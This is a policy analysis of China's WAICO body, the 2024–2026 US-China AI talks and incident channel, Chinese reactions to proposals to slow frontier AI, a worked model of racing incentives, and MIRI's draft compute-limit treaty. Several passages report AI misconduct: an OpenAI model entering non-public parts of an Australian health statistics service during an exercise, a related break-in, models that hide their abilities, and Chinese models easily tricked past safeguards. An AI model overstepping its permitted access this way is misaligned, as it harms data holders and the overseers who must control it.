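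China may gain more influence through funding than through its vote. Members pay annual contributions on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail. WAICO can also accept donations from governments, companies and individuals if the Council approves and the money doesn't distort the organisation's aims. Chinese AI companies could therefore help fund a body that coordinates rules for their products. A member that objected could leave with a year's notice.

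None of these functions lets WAICO inspect a developer, order a test, cap a training run or delay a release. Chinese officials have presented that as a reason to join. Four days after the signing, China's state television assured readers that joining would not bring "unnecessary constraints and restrictions" (不必要的约束和限制) on a country's AI development. The word "unnecessary" leaves room for some rules, but a government that wanted to cap training runs would be unlikely to recruit members this way.

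Magliveras thinks WAICO could still adopt binding principles without a new treaty, and that the UN would then find it hard to ignore them. It would be odd to start with a limit on frontier models, because China is the only member with developers near the frontier. The limit would restrict Chinese companies but not American ones. Even if the Chinese government wanted such a limit, it would have good reason to negotiate it elsewhere.

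### Safety forum or sales channel?

Supporters see WAICO as a way to include countries that had little part in making earlier AI rules. CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), from the Tsinghua centre that Fu Ying leads, emphasises that WAICO gives developing countries a stronger voice and offers them 5,000 training places. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and said the next day that "every nation needs a seat at the table".

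WAICO could also make AI safer in places that Western institutes rarely reach. Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, notes that some leading Chinese models, whose use is spreading, are easier to trick into ignoring their safeguards than comparable Western ones. If WAICO encouraged stricter testing, every country that runs the Chinese models would benefit. The Council can set up working groups and admit non-members as observers, so it could create a testing group and invite American or British specialists.

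Critics expect WAICO to spread Chinese technology and political preferences. In *WAICO and the Struggle to Shape the Global AI Order*, an Israeli analysis, Vaknin (2026) describes how a government could adopt a cheap Chinese model, train its staff on it and build services around it, with each step making a switch to a competitor more expensive. Cronin, in *How US Can Counter China's Emerging Tech Trap*, compares this dependence to the debts that poorer countries took on under China's Belt and Road programme. Vaknin advises Israel not to join WAICO, partly to protect its place in Pax Silica, an American-led group that cooperates on chips and supply chains.

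China's AI rules could spread along with its technology. Caster expects that officials who train and set standards through WAICO will come to see Chinese practice as normal and then promote it in more influential bodies. Basu thinks Beijing will use WAICO to agree on positions before UN meetings. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) says that "human control" in China effectively means control by Party bodies such as the CAC. A member that adopted Chinese safety rules might therefore also import censorship tools.

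The "tech trap" argument is weaker for open-weight models than for telephone networks, because a country that has downloaded a model can keep running it without China's permission, as Vaknin partly concedes. Developing countries can also accept the training and ignore the politics. Basu wrote in May 2026 that they had not endorsed Beijing's proposed institutions. Twenty-nine governments joined one two months later, but it requires very little of its members. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer finds the offer more attractive than China's earlier attempts at such organisations, but wants to see a wider range of countries join before she concludes that it is gaining support.

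For now, the evidence better supports the critics. State television listed three priorities: building AI capacity, matching supply with demand and supporting the UN. Testing models for dangerous abilities was not among them. Xi promised training, regional cooperation centres and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. Blablová suspects that WAICO mostly brings together work China was already doing with individual countries. Vaknin cites a Tsinghua study which found that WAICO's budget and operating methods had yet to be settled, so its priorities could still change. The clearest sign of a change would be a working group that published safety tests of Chinese models.

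### How much restraint has China accepted?

At level 1, China clearly supports talks and has repeatedly called for early warning about AI risks, but none of these forums requires it to tell other countries about an accident. It backs common standards, which could help prepare for shared testing at level 2, but it has not promised to exchange results or open a model to foreign institutes. The closest it has come to level 3 is the ban on using autonomous weapons, which would prohibit almost nothing that armies plan to build. It has not accepted a cap or halt (levels 4 and 5) in any of these forums.

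No multilateral body has asked China to accept a binding limit on AI. The United States has also avoided such limits, and it refused to sign even the Paris statement. China's record therefore can't show how it would respond to a serious proposal that bound American companies equally. The thresholds discussed in Seoul would have been a modest first test, but they were voluntary, and China's absence could have had more to do with who wrote the text than with its content.

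## The talks between China and the United States

China and the United States could agree on limits without any of these forums, because nearly every developer at or near the frontier is in one of the two countries. Their governments first held talks on AI in May 2024. By early December 2026 they had agreed to hold a dialogue and to warn each other of AI incidents (level 1), and their leaders had discussed keeping humans in charge of some military decisions (level 3). Neither government has promised to limit the models its companies build.

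| Meeting | Who met | What it produced on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | White House and State Department officials; China's foreign ministry | A first exchange of views |
| Lima, November 2024 | Biden and Xi | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Busan, October 2025 | Trump and Xi | A trade deal, with AI safety not among its main results |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Trump and Xi | Agreement to start a dialogue |
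| New York, 20 September 2026 | Scott Bessent and He Lifeng | The first AI dialogue under Trump |
| Washington, 23–25 September 2026 | Trump and Xi | A standing dialogue and an incident channel |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi | General words on human control, and a military understanding that only Washington has described |

### Geneva and Lima

According to Asia Society, the National Security Council's senior director for technology and the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology led the American delegation in Geneva. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led for China, rather than its arms-control department. Beijing apparently treated the talks as part of managing relations with Washington.

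The channel lapsed after Trump returned to office in January 2025. Asia Society mainly blames the channel's staffing, because generalists ran it and nobody involved had both technical knowledge of frontier models and authority over them. A simpler explanation is that a new administration dropped its predecessor's project. Technical staff might not have kept the channel going, given how the White House later treated the head of CAISI, its own testing centre.

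In Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026 Asia Society still called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The understanding covers only the decision, so a president who ordered a launch because an AI system had wrongly reported incoming missiles would not have broken it.

### From Busan to Beijing

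Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, to settle a trade war. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) begins with Chinese promises on fentanyl ingredients, rare earths and retaliation against American chip companies. Chips came up as a trade dispute, and the two leaders didn't agree to talks about AI itself until seven months later.

Beijing announced the talks first. After Trump's visit in May 2026, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two leaders had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that the White House had made no formal announcement, though Trump and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had confirmed the plan informally. Asia Society interprets the lack of a formal American announcement as an early sign that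 Washington was less prepared. Trump may also have preferred not to publicize cooperation on a technology where he had promised to beat China.

In July Reuters reported that Bessent would lead the American side in September, according to Quartz (2026). Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand. This account flattered Beijing and made the talks easier to defend in China, where an official who discussed American safety worries might otherwise have seemed to be giving in.

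### What each side wanted in September

*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the left-leaning American think tank Center for American Progress, describes the positions before the talks. Bessent wanted guardrails to keep powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state groups. Washington had also suggested that American and Chinese laboratories "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. On 8 September Bessent ruled out anything stronger, saying "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

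Around the start of September, China's state television published a post that many analysts read as Beijing's conditions. The broadcaster asked both sides to separate genuine security threats from "what is merely technological competition", and wanted the United States to prove first that any rules would bind American companies too. It also raised "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. Joint testing would be level 2, which is more than either government has since announced. However, the broadcaster may have raised the idea without Chinese negotiators having permission to offer it.

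The talks took place in New York on 20 September, during a round of trade negotiations. Vice-premier He Lifeng led for China, and Bessent led for the United States alongside the trade representative, Jamieson Greer. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has only one sentence on AI, at the end. Four days later, China's commerce ministry said the talks were the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The officials discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats (Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*).

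### Two versions of the Washington agreement

On the morning of his meeting with Xi, Trump wrote that super intelligence would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is" (The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi* (2026)). Xi suggested that the two countries continue their dialogue and jointly guard against the misuse of AI. The two countries then published separate lists of results. The American wording below comes from *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news report that quotes both lists. The Chinese wording comes from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

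| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |

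The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Beijing's text uses "AI" throughout. The two texts probably cover the same systems, because the White House was using "super intelligence" as a new name for AI, not as a term for machines far more intelligent than people. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes an order Trump signed four days after the summit to replace the term "artificial intelligence". Beijing had little reason to adopt Trump's label, especially as Chinese officials can't casually change standard wording.

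The other differences are small. An exchange in October would have satisfied the American wording, while the Chinese text specifies the month. "Established" suggests that the dialogue already exists, while "agree on the establishment" suggests that it still has to be set up.

The countries also describe their wider relationship differently. In May, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) based the relationship on "fairness and reciprocity". Beijing's September text has "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", and Bessent spoke in November of "balance and reciprocity". In Chinese diplomacy, "respect" usually includes respect for the Party's rule and its claim to Taiwan, so a dispute over either could harm AI talks.

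AI was seventh on Beijing's list of eight results. Below the list, the Chinese text adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The memorandum could matter if an AI accident affected military networks, though that sentence doesn't mention AI or the new incident channel. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report, calls the Chinese statement light on details. It also quotes Wang Zichen of a Beijing think tank, who saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as an attempt to make the improvement in relations last.

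### What the incident channel requires

Neither government has published a definition of an incident, named the officials who would make or take a call, or set a deadline. Bessent has said only that either government should be able to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that nobody has explained what the two sides should do after an alert.

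A recent case shows why the definition matters. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any individual's records. If the channel covers only serious damage, the United States would have had nothing to report to China. The case would qualify if the channel also covers models that ignore their limits, and Chinese researchers would probably learn more from it than from many more damaging accidents.

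Christopher LaRoche, who wrote about the channel for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, worries that one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack. If a Chinese company's model broke into an American power company's computers during a test, the Americans would see an intrusion from China and have to guess whether a spy agency was behind it. A call from Beijing could help, but only if the company had told the government promptly and an official had permission to make the call.

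The call would also help only if Washington believed it, and a government that had ordered a hack could falsely blame a runaway model. Computer logs might show whether the claim was true, but they could also reveal how the model works, so Beijing might refuse to share them. The two sides would need to agree in advance on what evidence to hand over. The Center for American Progress, which proposed an "AI red phone", acknowledges that the two countries have a mixed record of using their existing emergency lines.

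### Did the November round take place?

No separate session of the dialogue is publicly known to have taken place in November. On 17 November, EconoTimes reported that the governments had not announced a date. The governments may have met without announcing it, or they may have counted the conversation between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November as the promised exchange. It is also unknown whether Bessent and He would have led the delegations again.

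In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to the news report *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. China's public summary of the September agreement had not mentioned testing. An exchange of methods would be a modest start on level 2, but so far only the US government has said publicly that it expects one.

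### Shenzhen and the military understanding

The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting contains little about AI. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's security risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, not specifically for AI.

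BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) makes the stronger claim stated in its title. It also reports that the leaders discussed superintelligence without defining it. The phrase "minimum guardrails" is weak evidence that the two governments have accepted a common set of rules, because BigGo is a news aggregator and Xi's remarks on AI in Xinhua's account contain neither the word "guardrails" nor any list of measures.

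The next day Bessent told the American television channel CNBC about a more specific agreement, which he counted among the main achievements of Trump's trip (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). His two descriptions of it differ in meaning. In the one reported in headlines, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. But Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, also quotes him as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

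The broad version would cover a missile-defence system that fires within seconds and a drone that picks its own target. Few armed forces would accept that, and in February China and the United States had both declined to sign a voluntary text on military AI. The narrow version would let each government decide which actions are "major". It would go further than the Lima agreement by covering conventional as well as nuclear attacks, but it would permit most of the autonomous weapons that armed forces want to build.

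Beijing is not known to have confirmed either version. In Xinhua's account, Xi's sentence on AI doesn't mention the armed forces. "Always under human control" could include them, but Xi has used almost the same words about all kinds of AI since 2023. Bessent may have taken the general phrase as a promise about military AI, or Xi may have said more in private than his officials published. A week after Bessent's interview, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

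A Chinese text with the same promise would be the clearest confirmation, since officers in the People's Liberation Army have no reason to follow an American minister's summary. Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026) reports that on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, also announced agreements on energy and nuclear risks. It is unclear whether these agreements deal with AI.

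### What leaders can settle by themselves

Some agreements need little technical work. Biden and Xi could make the Lima promise without testing a model, because each already controlled the decision it covered. A meeting between leaders also gives Chinese officials the political authorisation they need to talk to Americans about AI. Three meetings in 2026 have probably made these conversations safer for them.

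Talks between leaders can't settle how dangerous a model must be to require a warning, or how to tell whether it is hiding its abilities. Specialists would have to work this out and then persuade officials with the power to act, which is difficult in both countries because of the gap between expertise and authority. Asia Society concludes that an agreement between leaders without institutions to do this work produces "a channel, not a process". It expects progress to take at least one to two years, and thinks several narrow arrangements are more likely than one treaty.

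The choice of Bessent and He gives the AI talks good access but less expertise. Both men report to leaders who want results from the trade talks, and they meet often. But the Treasury has never had a major role in AI, and Asia Society expects the department's small staff to be stretched. The Chinese side, under He, also focuses on economics. Neither man has authority over the people who test models or over the military. Negotiators could also be tempted to trade a safety measure for a tariff cut, or to suspend the AI talks during a trade dispute. Beijing listed the AI dialogue separately from trade in September, so the two may yet be handled separately.

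CAISI would be the natural American counterpart for Chinese testers. But in June, administration officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its evaluations while they implemented a new executive order. CAISI has also written the US government's assessments of Chinese models, which makes it an awkward partner for the companies it has tested.

The choice of topic could matter as much as the choice of officials. Washington wanted to start with AI-directed cyberattacks, but each government accuses the other of hacking and neither wants to reveal what its own models can do. Asia Society thinks biological, radiological and nuclear dangers would be easier to discuss, because neither country wants a small group to acquire such weapons. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting by sharing limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, though he warns that distrust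 could block even that.

### Obstacles in Washington

Trump's position limits what his negotiators can offer. In Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's call for human control. After the September summit he had said that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. That month he also said, "Whoever wins with AI wins," according to ABC News. These views are compatible with an emergency telephone line but hard to reconcile with a limit that would constrain American companies. They also let Beijing look cooperative while giving up little, as it did at the Paris summit.

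The United States also tightened limits on exporting advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see the new curbs as a test of the improved relationship. American officials can defend the controls as a safety measure, since with fewer chips a rival can build fewer powerful models, but the controls look to Beijing like the "technological competition" that state television wanted to keep separate from security. The meeting still went ahead, so chip controls have not so far stopped China from holding talks.

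American secrecy also complicates the talks. By September the Trump administration had built what the Center for American Progress calls a secret, de facto licensing system for frontier models. It had also used export rules against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which were off the market for weeks. These steps partly meet the Chinese demand that rules apply to American companies first. But Chinese officials can't read the licensing rules, and Asia Society says the order on Fable barred foreign nationals from using the model. A similar order would keep Chinese specialists from testing an American model with their American counterparts.

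## What restraint Beijing could accept, and on what terms

In September 2026 the head of an American AI company published a plan to slow frontier AI and called for China's cooperation. The Chinese replies were hostile, but they mostly attacked the plan's terms for China. Officials did not say whether they would accept slower development on better terms.

### Amodei's proposal and the Chinese replies

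Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, each frontier company would let outside evaluators work inside it with much the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do whatever its rivals did. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei argued that even an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger. His plan is a level 4 limit because pacing, he wrote, "does not mean halting model training."

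Amodei was in effect asking China to slow down alongside a rival that meant to stay ahead. He wanted Washington to keep advanced chips and the machines that make them out of China, stop smugglers, and prevent Chinese companies from using foreign data centres remotely, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (The News International, 2026) also quotes his aim of keeping "democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible".

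The foreign ministry first answered briefly on 14 September. In Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), the spokesman, Guo Jiakun, condemns confrontation and asks all parties to promote AI's "open and inclusive development". The next day a Bloomberg reporter asked him to elaborate, and to say how China judged the risk that AI could help people make biological weapons. Guancha's *事关AI风险，中方再回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives his full answer. Guo said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly governments must improve their measures against loss of control. He said a few countries or companies could hardly find an effective solution alone, and that the UN should be the main channel. He cited TC260's new safety framework but gave no view on biological weapons or on slowing down.

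*Global Times* was angrier and more specific. The Chinese text of its commentary, carried in Beijing Daily's *瞄准中国AI！* ("Targeting China's AI!"; 2026), accepts that rapid progress in AI has created a danger of losing control that all humanity shares. *Global Times* objected to the sequence, in which the United States would first use controls to widen its lead and only then offer conditional talks on slowing down together. In the English version, quoted in The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026), it warned that shutting China out would increase the "risks of loss of control", which is a reason to include China in a limit rather than to reject limits.

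Other critics questioned Amodei's motives. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models, and Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) develops the same charge. A slowdown that kept chips from Chinese rivals would help Anthropic's business, whatever Amodei's reasons for proposing it. Stan reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that America was pursuing "technological hegemony". ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports similar remarks from the ministry, but as a reply to a separate American accusation that Chinese companies were copying American models.

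So in its official replies, China objected to the terms and said nothing about slowing down. A government willing to slow down under an equal agreement might have answered this way, but so might one that had no intention of slowing down and found chip controls an easier subject. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI sees "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia says that China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause designed by American companies, because it regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability". Both could be right, since Wagner was talking about the dangers of AI and Su about a pause.

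A second test came on 30 November, when, according to The Next Web, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on revisable limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. By early December the Chinese government had given no publicly known reply. The closest to a Chinese response was Gao Wen's remark in Hong Kong, two days after the proposal, that "development is paramount". Gao objected to slowing down in principle, but he was speaking as a scientist.

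### Why Beijing might join, and why it might refuse

The simplest reason for China to join is that its officials now describe much the same danger as Amodei. He said he changed his mind about slowing down partly because AI had begun to help build its successors. Two days after his essay appeared, TC260 warned of the same trend. But China may still disagree about the remedy. Its approach so far has been to supervise AI more closely while using it more.

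The Party's fear of disorder might matter more. The Center for American Progress argues that the leadership cares above all about staying in power, and that a rogue AI could threaten its rule by causing chaos across the country. The think tank suspects that Chinese leaders worry less about their own laboratories, which they believe they control, than about an American company rushing out a model to please investors. It offers no Chinese evidence for this, though the guess is plausible. If it is right, Beijing has a strong reason to want American restraint but a weaker one to restrain its own companies, except in return for an American promise.

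Leaders may also be confident that they could cope with an accident. Su argues that central control over infrastructure could help China respond to an AI disaster better than the United States could. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment cautions that neither government seems ready for a real loss of control. The more Beijing shares Su's confidence, the less it will give up to prevent an accident.

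Another argument for joining is that a country in second place loses less when everyone stops. The strength of this argument depends on the type of limit. If no country may build models above a fixed ceiling, Chinese companies can keep working until they reach it and erase the American lead. If each country must instead wait a minimum time between generations of models, both advance at the same speed and China stays half a year behind for as long as the agreement lasts. Amodei wants to preserve the American lead, so his version would give China little reason to sign. A ceiling would suit Beijing much better, as long as Chinese companies had enough chips to reach it.

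The first reason Beijing might refuse a limit on new frontier models is economic growth. The current five-year plan relies on AI, and local governments offer AI companies funding and cheaper rent. But under such a limit, factories and hospitals could still use existing models, which most of them have barely started to do. The limit would mainly hurt a few developers and their investors, along with any industry waiting for AI agents reliable enough to work alone.

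Chinese engineers also feel that they can't leave the race. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who writes the low-level code that makes chips run models efficiently. Liu expects AI to match his work within six months or a year. He keeps going because, if he held up training at DeepSeek, other companies' models would still advance and end his career "in the exact same manner." This is an argument for a common limit, since stopping alone wouldn't save his career. His other concern is harder for a limit to address, because he wants the best AI to be cheap and open to everyone and doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide that. A limit that left either company permanently in front would produce the outcome he fears.

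The most common objection in the September replies is distrust of American intentions, and there is plenty in American texts to support it. In a paper on how the rivalry might look in 2028, Anthropic described America's present task as "largely to avoid squandering our advantage". Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on frontier safety would even look like while Washington restricts China's access to computing power.

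The Center for American Progress replies that agreements need mutual self-interest, not mutual trust. It adds that Washington has already "mostly" met the demand of China's state television that rules bind American companies first. The broadcaster had called for investigations of American developers and for third-party audits. Several American states have opened investigations into OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. American licensing even exempts Chinese open-weight models. "Mostly" is too strong, because the licensing rules are secret and the audits are more than a year away. But Beijing would find it easier to accept American promises based on published laws than promises based on a president's word.

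### Is China racing towards general AI?

How much Beijing would give up by accepting a limit also depends on its aims. American reporting often contrasts the two countries' strategies. ABC News, for example, describes American companies as using vast computing power to pursue the most advanced models, while China tries to get its cheaper open models adopted around the world. If that fully describes China's aims, it would give up little by accepting a ceiling on frontier models.

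In a Jamestown Foundation paper, *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, Johnson (2025) argues that the Party treats frontier research and wide use of AI as parts of one strategy. The national AI plan of 2017 already listed general models as a research goal. In 2020 the city of Beijing and two ministries backed a new institute devoted to AGI, and in 2023 the city promised to explore "new paths toward AGI". Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for general AI, and Shanghai named several branches of AGI research to support. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal.

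These examples show that Chinese cities, institutes and companies are pursuing AGI, but they are weaker evidence about the national leadership. Johnson concedes that Xi did not use the term "AGI" in his 2018 speech to the Politburo, and infers the ambition from Xi's demand for breakthroughs at the frontier. The Chinese word for "general" (通用) is also ambiguous, because officials use it for ordinary general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The AI+ programme is mostly about putting existing kinds of AI to use, though Johnson reads it as making "applied AGI" a national benchmark. Local governments also tend to name their subsidies after whatever Beijing seems to favour.

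The dispute also affects American policy. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a common belief in Washington that the first country to build something like AGI wins, and criticises the zero-sum thinking that follows from it. If American officials overestimate China's ambition, they will tighten chip controls, which gives Beijing a reason to want its own frontier models as insurance.

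In China, companies and some institutes are probably aiming at AGI while most officials work on adoption. The leadership has published no date for achieving AGI and no plan to prioritize it over everything else. Beijing could therefore accept a ceiling on the largest models more easily than a government whose overriding goal was to build them first. A ban on open-weight releases would be harder for it to accept, because its plan to spread Chinese AI abroad relies heavily on such releases.

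### A worked model with invented numbers

A simple model helps show how these considerations interact. All its numbers are invented, so only the comparisons between results matter.

Suppose that China and the United States each decide whether to race or to restrain their developers. Beijing believes that there is a chance *p* of a catastrophe if both race, half that chance if only one does, and none if neither does. It also believes that the United States will race with chance *q*. A catastrophe costs China 100 points. Leaving catastrophe aside, China gets 0 if both restrain, −2 if both race and +5 if it races alone. If it restrains alone it loses *L*, which stands for lost customers, influence and military strength. Adding the expected cost of a catastrophe gives China these results:

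| | United States restrains | United States races |
|---|---|---|
| China restrains | 0 | −L − 50p |
| China races | 5 − 50p | −2 − 100p |

Beijing weights the right-hand column by *q* and the left-hand column by 1 − *q*:

Restrain: q(−L − 50p) = −Lq − 50pq

Race: (1 − q)(5 − 50p) + q(−2 − 100p) = 5 − 7q − 50p − 50pq

Both lines contain −50pq, which cancels. Restraint is the better choice when

50p > 5 + (L − 7)q.

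The left side is the danger that China adds by racing, and the right side is what it expects to lose by holding back. With *q* at 0.5 and *L* at 10, the right side is 5 + 3 × 0.5 = 6.5, so restraint is better if Beijing puts the chance of catastrophe above 13 per cent. If *L* is 30, the right side is 16.5 and the threshold is 33 per cent. Other values give the following thresholds for *p*:

| Chance that the US races (q) | L = 10 | L = 30 |
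|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 15% | 51% |

Scientists can change *p* if leaders listen to them. A leader who put it at 10 per cent would race in all six cases, and one who put it at 20 per cent would choose restraint in four of them. These figures are within the range of real estimates. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that many experts see about a 10 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction, and that Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-wide catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent.

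Verification lowers *q*, because Washington is less likely to cheat if Beijing would notice. The larger *L* is, the more this matters. Verification should also lower *L*, since a country that discovers cheating early loses less before it can respond. But Beijing has reason to raise its estimate of *q* every time President Trump says that "whoever wins AI wins".

Chip controls raise *L*, because if China paused while America raced, it could not buy the chips it needed to recover. They also reduce the reward for racing alone, because China could do less with an American pause. If the controls raise *L* from 10 to 30 and cut the reward from 5 to 2, then with *q* at 0.5 the threshold rises from 13 to 30 per cent, making Chinese restraint less likely overall. Washington could reverse the effect by offering chips in stages as China complied and stopping sales if it cheated.

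The model treats Beijing as a single decision-maker, although the security services and the planning agency would choose different numbers. It also ignores other countries and lets each side decide only once, when in reality each could watch the other and adjust.

Two of its assumptions matter more than these omissions. One is that Chinese and American racing are equally dangerous. Suppose Beijing agrees with the Center for American Progress's guess, and thinks that American racing alone carries 90 per cent of the danger and Chinese racing alone only 10 per cent. The left side of the condition falls to 10*p*. With *q* at 0.5 and *L* at 10, the threshold rises from 13 to 65 per cent. Fear of American laboratories would then give China almost no reason to hold back unilaterally.

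The model also assumes that China's choice has no effect on America's, but an agreement is meant to create that effect. Suppose the dangers are again equal and *L* is still 30, but the United States has a 10 per cent chance of racing if China restrains and a 90 per cent chance if China races. Beijing should then restrain if it puts the chance of catastrophe above about 2 per cent, compared with 33 per cent when the choices were independent. In this model, an American promise to restrain if China does, which Beijing can check, achieves far more than persuading Chinese leaders to worry more.

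### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed plan for such an exchange comes from MIRI, the American group that campaigns for a halt. Scher and colleagues drafted an agreement that would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until developers know how to build it safely. They want the United States and China to lead it because neither could stop alone for long. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that a pause by the two countries alone would last until the next developer caught up, probably in a couple of years.

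The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones unrestricted. DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the maximum. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows at what size models become dangerous, and because better methods make a model of any given size more capable each year. Because of the second problem, they would also restrict research into new training methods. People could keep using existing models.

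To enforce the limits, governments would first have to find the world's AI chips. Intelligence agencies and police would trace sales, measure electricity use, carry out inspections and listen to whistleblowers. Nobody could then keep more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building. If each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a hidden group of 16 could reach 10²² operations, the level at which training requires approval, in about two weeks. It would need about four years to reach 10²⁴, the level at which the agreement prohibits training outright.

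At first, inspectors would have constant physical access to the monitored chips to check whether the chips were running old models or training new ones. Later, tamper-resistant devices in the chips could do some of this checking.

| Provision | What Beijing would have to do | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| No training above 10²⁴ operations | Stop its leading developers from training new frontier models | China would give up its attempt to overtake the United States |
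| Approval from 10²² to 10²⁴ | Let an international body judge mid-sized projects | Foreigners would learn what Chinese laboratories are working on |
| Limits on research | Stop some work on better training methods | These methods help China to make up for scarce chips |
| Registration of chips | Declare every large cluster, including military ones | The list would expose smuggled chips |
| Inspection | Admit foreigners to data centres | Inspectors could spy |
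| A council that begins with two members | Share control with Washington | China has told developing countries that the UN should lead |

Some of this would appeal to Beijing. The council would make China America's equal from the first day. Because the training limit is a ceiling, it would also erase the American lead, which Scher and colleagues list among the drawbacks. A two-member council would contradict Guo's statement that a few countries can't solve the problem alone, but China could present it as a first step and invite others to join.

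The register of chips would cause trouble immediately, because some Chinese companies have built models with smuggled American chips and declaring those chips would amount to a confession. Washington would need to promise in advance not to punish anything the register revealed. Including military computers would be even harder, because it would require the Central Military Commission's consent, but an agreement that exempted them would be worth little.

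If the test-ban talks are a guide, Beijing might accept inspectors but would resist MIRI's proposed reliance on informants and foreign intelligence. Washington might find reciprocal inspections just as hard to accept, because they would put Chinese inspectors in the data centres of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

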